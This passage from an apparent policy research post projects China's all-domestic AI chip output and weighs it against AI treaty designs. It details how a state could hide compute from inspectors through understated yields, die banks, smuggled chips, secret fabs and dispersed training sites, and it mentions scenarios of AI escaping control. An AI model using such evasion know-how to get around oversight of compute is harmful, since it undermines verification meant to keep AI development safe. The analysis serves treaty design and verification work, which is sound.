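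| 730,000 H100e (2030 high case) | 24 million | 8.1 million | 2.4 million |

A trial line that made 62,000 H100e a year and never expanded could therefore never fill Colossus 2 at a 9% annual failure rate. It would take 14 years to accumulate 500,000 H100e. At a 30% failure rate, the total in service would reach 100,000 H100e within two years but level off at about 200,000.

Losses matter much less when output is growing fast. In the central case, chips made in 2035 are more than half of that year's stock, so most chips are too new to have failed. Raising the failure rate from 9% to 30% delays reaching 1.11 million H100e by only two months in the central case, but by eight years in the low case.

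### Years to each target

The next table adds four months to get from a finished accelerator to a working cluster, the lag that Cottier and Bye assume between the sale of an Ascend and its use. This follows SMIC's eight months from blank wafer to accelerator, so a wafer takes about a year to become part of a cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) finds that buildings at Huawei's flagship AI campus in Inner Mongolia take about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. This needn't add to the delay, because China could start building before it had the chips.

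Each cell gives the year in which China reaches the target. The numbers in brackets are the years since the first all-domestic chip and the years since December 2026.

| Target | High | Central | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2030 (2; 3) | 2031 (1.5; 4.5) | 2036 (3.5; 9.5) |
| 500,000 H100e | 2030 (3; 4) | 2033 (3.5; 6.5) | 2040 (8; 14) |
| Colossus 2 | 2031 (3.5; 4.5) | 2034 (4.5; 7.5) | 2045 (13; 19) |
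| 5 million H100e | 2033 (5.5; 6.5) | 2036 (6.5; 9.5) | 2060s (34; 40) |

In the low case, the first chips appear in 2033, and output then rises by about 18,000 H100e a year, in line with the slow path for scanners. The distant dates in that column depend on the assumption that nothing about Chinese scanners or yields improves for decades, so they are better read as meaning that the cluster would not be completed in any period worth planning for. The central case takes less time than the high case to get from its first chip to 100,000 H100e, but only because the high case starts two years earlier with very small output.

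In the central case, the first all-domestic chip is about three years away. Once production starts, China passes 100,000 H100e in under two years and Colossus 2 in under five. If Chinese scanners took an extra year to become capable of printing the finest layers, every date in that column would be a year later.

### A frontier that keeps growing

Colossus 2 will grow before 2034. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 with more than twice Colossus 2's present power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Sales growth has since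 slowed, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

If the largest site grew at that slower rate from June 2026, it would have about 69 million H100e by the end of 2030. China's all-domestic stock in the central case would then be less than a thousandth of that. The stock would fall further behind from 2030 to 2035 because it would grow more slowly than the largest site, averaging about 2.4-fold a year. In the high case, the stock starts closer to the largest site but grows only twofold a year.

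The frontier can't grow at that rate for a decade, because by the end of 2035 a single site would have nearly 7 billion H100e and, even with ten times the energy efficiency of Colossus 2, would use more electricity than the United States does now. But the frontier could grow much more slowly and still stay ahead. If it grew 20% a year from its June 2026 level, the central case wouldn't catch up until 2037.

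A freeze changes the answer completely, because the same output then reaches the target in a countable number of years. The date depends heavily on when the freeze comes. Suppose the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year until a treaty stops it:

| Frontier freezes | Size of the largest site | Central case catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 level | 1.1 million H100e | 2034 |
| End of 2027 | 4.4 million H100e | 2036 |
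| End of 2028 | 11 million H100e | 2038 |

### Power

An Ascend cluster needs far more electricity than an Nvidia cluster with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus, where nearly all the chips are 910Cs, has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW. That is 2.1 kW per H100e, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2. The 950 seems to need even more power per H100e, because each chip has less arithmetic performance but still needs its own memory and network links. Epoch AI projects that a new building full of 950DTs will add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. At that rate, matching Colossus 2's compute would take 4 GW.

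Part of the gap comes from the whole system, not just the chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's 384-chip system, which draws 559 kW, with an Nvidia rack that draws 145 kW. The Nvidia rack delivers 2.3 times as much compute per watt.

China could probably supply 4 GW of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes its vast construction of power plants as a way to narrow the gap with the United States, and DeepSeek is already planning a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia. Money would be a bigger burden than electricity for a company, though perhaps not for a state. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e and Colossus 2 about $32,000.

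### Two million weak chips

Matching Colossus 2 would take 2.2 million Ascend 950s, more than four times as many as in Huawei's largest announced design for the chip, which joins 64 systems of 8,192 chips each. Based on figures in Notebookcheck, that design would deliver about 260,000 H100e and cover 64,000 square metres.

The links between chips add more parts that can fail. Huawei's 384-chip system has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware. There would also be more chip failures in total, because there are more chips. If 9% of chips failed each year, a training run on 100,000 H100s would lose one about every hour, while a run on enough 950s to provide the same compute would lose one every half hour. In a tightly coupled run, each loss can stop all the other chips until the software recovers.

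Operators deal with this by keeping spares. Cui and colleagues found that servers in their system were available 99.5% of the time and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity. Accumulating that extra capacity would delay the central case by only a few months.

### Software

Analysts disagree about how much of an Ascend chip's performance developers can use. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls it "already mature and well developed", partly because DeepSeek's engineers have been writing code for it. In September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

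There is less evidence from large training runs. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek intends to use its next large batch of Ascends to answer users' requests and has no plans to train on them. Still, all-domestic chips won't exist in quantity until the 2030s, so Huawei has years to improve its software on chips made with foreign tools. If the problem persisted and the chips did only half the useful work of Nvidia's, the central case would need about ten more months to reach each of the larger targets, because its stock more than doubles every year. The low case would need about four more years to reach 500,000 H100e.

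### Competing with civilian demand

The share of chips that China can spare for one project matters more than any of these technical losses. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its Inner Mongolia site. Those chips equal about 82,000 H100e, so this one company would use more than the central case's entire all-domestic output in 2030. Chinese demand is already so strong that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). McGuire expects the shortage to get worse.

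Cottier and Bye estimate that by August, Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had received only 11% of all the 910Cs sold. This gives a rough idea of how widely China spreads its chips in normal times. The table shows how the central case changes if a single project gets only part of the all-domestic stock.

| Target | All chips | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 |
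| 500,000 H100e | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 |
| Colossus 2 | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 |
| 5 million H100e | 2036 | 2040 | Mid-2040s |

In an emergency, a government could take much more than a tenth of the new all-domestic chips, especially if older chips kept civilian services running. But taking nearly all the new chips would leave Chinese companies without any for years.

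## Would this much compute matter under an AI treaty?

How much this compute would matter depends on what the treaty limits. If the treaty banned large training runs outright, about 200 undeclared Ascend chips would be enough to violate it, so China's first working all-domestic fab would matter immediately. If the treaty let monitored compute keep growing, all-domestic chips would be a tiny part of the world's total for most of the 2030s and would matter mainly as replacements for hidden chips that wore out.

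### A cap on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of the first kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also locate existing chips, track new ones and restrict research into better algorithms.

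The cap is low by today's standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the coalition could change it later.

The number of training operations that a stock of chips can perform is

F = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of H100e, p the peak speed of one H100, u the share of that speed the training run achieves, and t the time in seconds. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 peaks at 0.989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. That is more than a thousand times the draft's cap.

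| Stock in H100e | Example | Operations a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.7 years |
| 100 | About 200 Ascend 950s | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 months |
| 62,000 | All-domestic output in 2030, central case | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 13 hours |
| 500,000 | The covert project in Plan A, described below | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 hours |

A new fab could make 100 H100e from one batch of 25 wafers. At the 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre assumed earlier for a new fab, each wafer supplies about 4 H100e after packaging losses. The fab could use ordinary memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR. So any amount of all-domestic output would count under this treaty, except perhaps test wafers from a line that doesn't work yet.

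Even a permitted cluster of 16 H100e could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold for monitoring in three weeks. Six of them linked over the internet could reach the threshold for the ban in about a year, if the connections didn't slow them down much. Counting chips is therefore not enough to enforce the draft's limits, which is one reason the draft also relies on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

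### A growing monitored total

In July 2026, a month after its lithography forecast, the AI Futures Project published a very different proposal, called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this plan through a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. Auditors in chip factories, including SMIC's, would make sure every new chip went to a licensed data centre. Both countries would move their existing chips to these data centres and inspect each other's. Companies could keep training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how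 to make superintelligence safe.

Plan A is designed to get most AI progress from more compute and to slow improvements in algorithms. Companies would have to publish their research, so a secret project could copy any new algorithm, but it would still need its own data centres.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and a covert Chinese project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Roughly half of the 200 million are used for AI research. If the covert project used all its chips for research, it would take 200 days to do as much computing as the monitored researchers do in one.

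All-domestic chips would not change that ratio quickly. In the central case, China accumulates 4.5 million H100e of these chips by the end of 2035. The table compares that stock with the monitored total at several growth rates, assuming that China declares none of the chips.

| Yearly growth of the monitored stock from 2029 | Monitored stock at the end of 2035 | All-domestic stock as a share of it |
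|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million H100e | 2.3% |
| 20% | 720 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3.4 billion | 0.13% |
| 100% | 26 billion | 0.02% |

The scenario in the last row is probably impossible because of the electricity it would need. But even at 20% growth, China would have to hide every all-domestic chip it ever made to reach 0.6% of the monitored stock.

### What a declared factory could hide

Most chips made with only Chinese tools would presumably come from known factories. Inspectors could count wafers at SMIC just as easily if they were made with Chinese scanners. They could no longer use ASML's order records as a cross-check, but a treaty that put inspectors inside the factory wouldn't depend on those records.

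Yield would be a bigger problem for inspectors. Suppose a fab reports that 27% of its compute dies work when 35% do. If the declared dies supply 1 million H100e a year, the undeclared working dies could supply another 300,000, which is more than China's all-domestic output in 2032 in the central case. Outside estimates of SMIC's yields vary enough that either number is believable. Inspectors would need to watch the electrical tests, check how many cores worked on each die and see the failed dies destroyed.

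A die bank made before the treaty would be harder still to find. If SMIC used a tenth of its estimated advanced capacity to secretly make Ascend dies for one year, it could start 72,000 wafers. At a 35% yield and with ordinary memory, those wafers would provide about 730,000 H100e after packaging losses. The dies would fit in a small warehouse. SMIC could make them with imported scanners, years before China had a usable scanner of its own.

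### Chips already in hiding

Plan A would also miss some finished chips. Alexander reports that Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by looking for huge data centres and following sales records. He applies the remaining 1.5% to China's own chips. If China had 9% of the world's 200 million H100e, roughly its share at the end of 2025, the missing chips would total about 270,000 H100e. If the 1.5% is instead a share of the world's chips, the total would be 3 million.

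The plan separately estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval). The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the United States would find the chips.

Smuggled Nvidia chips would be an obvious way to start such a stockpile. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100e of chips alleged to be diverted or missing in court cases and press investigations, reduces that total to account for false or failed cases, and then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of the trade comes to light. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume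 each one handles. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

The biggest alleged scheme, involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro, accounts for about 141,000 H100e, more than twice what China makes in 2030 with all-domestic tools in the central case.

Public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about half a year. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. Treaty inspectors who relied on procurement and customs records would therefore miss nearly all of the trade.

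China could leave smuggled chips off its declaration with less risk than it could leave off chips in Nvidia's records, because the United States doesn't know where the smuggled ones are. The Chinese government may know, since selling them is legal inside China and many probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres. At a 9% yearly failure rate, about 500,000 of the 660,000 H100e would still work at the start of 2029, which happens to be the size of Plan A's covert project.

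| Possible source of undeclared compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Diversion before a deal, by Plan A's estimate | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 |
| A tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity for one year | 730,000 |
| One year of understated yield at a fab declaring 1 million | 300,000 |
| All-domestic output in 2030, central case | 62,000 |
| All-domestic stock at the end of 2033, central case | 989,000 |

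Until about 2032, then, chips that China made or bought before the treaty would be a bigger concern for inspectors than any fab that uses only Chinese-built tools.

Phones and laptops are a much less likely source. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander's reply to critics, cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could not link that many without people noticing. Plan A does identify a boom in consumer electronics as a risk, and suggests limits or redesigned chips if production were heading for twice its present level.

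### Hidden chips wear out

A hidden stockpile shrinks every year as chips fail, but a secret factory can keep adding to it. At a 9% annual failure rate, a stockpile of 500,000 H100e hidden at the start of 2029 would fall by half in a little over seven years.

| End of year | Left of 500,000 hidden H100e | All-domestic stock, central case | A tenth of that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 414,000 | 62,000 | 6,000 |
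| 2032 | 343,000 | 447,000 | 45,000 |
| 2034 | 284,000 | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| 2035 | 258,000 | 4.5 million | 450,000 |

If China hid every chip it made with only Chinese-built tools, the hidden chips would overtake the original stockpile in 2032. If it hid a tenth of them, that would happen in 2035. Negotiators could mostly ignore Chinese toolmaking in a treaty meant to last five years, but not in one meant to last until 2040.

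### How small could a secret fab be?

To accumulate 500,000 H100e in five years, a secret fab would have to supply about 120,000 a year. At the yield assumed for a new fab, that would take 2,500 logic wafers a month and about three of the slower Chinese scanners. If the chips used HBM, the project would also need about 7,500 memory wafers a month and three or four more scanners. It could avoid making memory by buying ordinary phone memory instead, which China produces in such large quantities that nobody would notice the purchases.

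Three scanners is a very small number, and it understates what a secret fab would need. A fab that small would need a spare for almost every type of machine, its own supply of photoresist, and staff who could fix a 7 nm-class process without help from colleagues elsewhere. Building a secret fab alongside a declared one would also divide China's scarcest engineers just when they were needed to raise the declared fab's yield.

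The finished chips would be easier to find than smuggled Nvidia chips because they would use more power for the same compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 500,000 H100e of Ascend 950s would draw about 1.8 GW, compared with 430 MW for Nvidia chips.

Splitting the chips among many sites would help to hide them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could spread a large training run over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A covert project of 500,000 H100e would need almost 200 such sites. Each would draw about 9 MW and look like many ordinary data centres or factories. So far, decentralised training works poorly at scale. Alexander notes that the largest such run had reached only about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run. A treaty would give cheaters a strong reason to improve the method.

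For this reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They describe the chip supply chain as narrow and easy to monitor, which is the best argument against worrying about a secret fab. That argument is weaker for an all-Chinese supply chain. There would still be few companies to watch, perhaps fewer than now, but all of them would answer to the government suspected of cheating. MIRI's draft covers this danger in general terms. It lists looser bottlenecks in the supply chain among the developments that could make reliable verification impossible, and gives this as a reason to reach an agreement soon.

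People would probably be a better source of evidence about a secret fab than satellites. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and a fab needs far more people than a warehouse of smuggled chips. A fab also has to stay secret for longer, through construction, years of poor yields and years of accumulating chips. If foreign intelligence had a 15% chance of finding the fab each year, the fab would have a 44% chance of staying hidden for five years and a 20% chance of staying hidden for ten. The 15% is only illustrative, because nobody has a good estimate. The nearest evidence is Epoch AI's assumption that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but smuggled chips pass between many more people.

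### What could a small covert project achieve?

Plan A calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) and gain a decisive advantage. Its main reason is that AI research needs a lot of compute for experiments. Researchers with 0.5% of their rivals' compute can copy published results but will have trouble testing their own ideas at scale.

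Better algorithms could undermine this argument by far outweighing the loss of chips. If each year's algorithms needed a third of the compute that the previous year's did for the same result, a stockpile losing 9% of its chips a year would still become 2.7 times as capable every year. After five years, the remaining chips could do work that would have required 76 million H100e at the start.

The monitored companies would get the same improvements, though, so the covert project would stay just as far behind. The two treaty designs rest on different views of the danger. One view is that a covert AI is dangerous only if it can overpower everyone else's AI. A small project would then be tolerable in a world with 200 million H100e, because it would have far less compute than everyone else. The other view is that any AI above some level of capability is dangerous, whatever other AIs exist, because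 it could escape control or design a weapon. In that case, the covert project's smaller share of compute does little to reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues hold this second view about superintelligence, so their draft restricts algorithm research as well as chips.

A covert project might also give China a head start if the treaty collapsed. Under the MIRI draft, that head start could be enormous, because for years nobody else would have trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, while the covert project could have reached 10²⁷. Under Plan A, both countries would already have vast monitored data centres on their own soil, which they could then use for unrestricted research. If China had 9% of the world's compute, its declared chips would outnumber the 500,000 covert ones by 36 to 1, so the covert chips would add little.

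China's toolmakers might matter more than its hidden chips after such a collapse. The United States would presumably cut off China's access to foreign chips, memory and machines at once. If China had a working domestic supply chain, even a small and fully declared one, it could start expanding it openly. Negotiators on both sides would know this beforehand.

Alexander expects any deal to weaken with time. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after barely two years, and the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or so, before a covert project could catch up. The MIRI draft would instead last until the safety problem is solved. In the central case, all-domestic chips reach 5 million H100e in 2036, so a halt of several decades would have to hold while China could make large numbers of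 AI chips without foreign help.

### Critics of Plan A

The least convincing part of Plan A may be the decision to build so much compute. In a follow-up list of research ideas, Larsen (2026) cites researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because if the deal broke down, governments could quickly use them for the intelligence explosion the treaty was meant to prevent. Larsen suggests studying a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, and thinks it might be easier to enforce.

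In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a member of the Lightcone team, which helped produce the scenario, made a similar proposal. This "Plan A*" would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which the commenter thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another idea is to dismantle the chip supply chain and then watch for anyone rebuilding it.

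These alternatives would make a secret Chinese fab much more important. If a treaty had frozen the world's stock at its end-of-2025 level of about 22 million H100e and China hid all its all-domestic chips, they would pass 1% of that stock in 2032 in the central case. With the stock frozen at 200 million, they would pass 1% in 2034. If the stock kept growing by 20% a year, they would still be below 1% at the end of 2035. Plan A's large monitored stock is therefore its main protection against covert projects, though it is also the biggest danger if the deal fails.

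A different critic in the same discussion objected to making research public, because they expect researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wants governments to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries. If this is right, no achievable count of chips would be accurate enough, and neither Chinese scanners nor smuggled GPUs would make much difference. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Neither gave evidence that settles this, and it may be the most important disagreement about Plan A. The plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, but requiring companies to publish their algorithms seems likely to work against that.

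The authors also expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project remains, but this relies partly on technology that doesn't exist yet, namely working lie detectors and better ways of verifying what a data centre is doing. Without those, they still think the United States would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e, but they are less sure. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

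Complaints that Plan A would create a surveillance state seem weaker. Alexander compares its rules for chip factories, large buyers and data centres with American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice nothing. Extending such inspections to toolmakers would add only a few companies. But the inspections would intrude much more on the Chinese government, which would have to let American inspectors see the machines it built to escape American pressure.

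### When would a treaty have to count scanners?

Under the MIRI draft, undeclared output of 100 H100e a year would be enough for a banned training run. China would pass that level with its first all-domestic chips. These chips could come as early as 2028, made with scanners built in 2026, so inspectors would have to account for every scanner built since 2026.

Plan A could tolerate more. With losses of 9% a year, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e needs 45,000 H100e of new chips a year to stay the same size, and about 165,000 to double in five years.

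| Year in which total all-domestic output passes the level | High | Central | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e a year (MIRI draft) | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 45,000 a year (hidden stock stops shrinking) | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 165,000 a year (hidden stock doubles in five years) | 2030 | 2032 | Early 2040s |

These are the earliest years in which the output could matter, because they are calculated as if all of it were secret. If China hid only a tenth of it, undeclared output in the central case would pass 45,000 H100e a year in 2033 and 165,000 in 2035. So Plan A would need to include Chinese toolmaking in its accounting by about 2030 to be safe, and by 2033 at the latest if the central case is right.

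If a deal were signed at the start of 2029, China would already have between 23 and 65 Chinese-built immersion scanners, depending on how fast production had grown, as well as the hundreds it had bought from ASML. Inspectors would have to find almost all of them, because one slow Chinese scanner, used only for logic, could in principle supply the 45,000 H100e a year needed to keep the hidden stock from shrinking. Aishengna's records might be incomplete or false, but every scanner needs a projection lens, so counting lenses at the optics factories would be a good way to check them.
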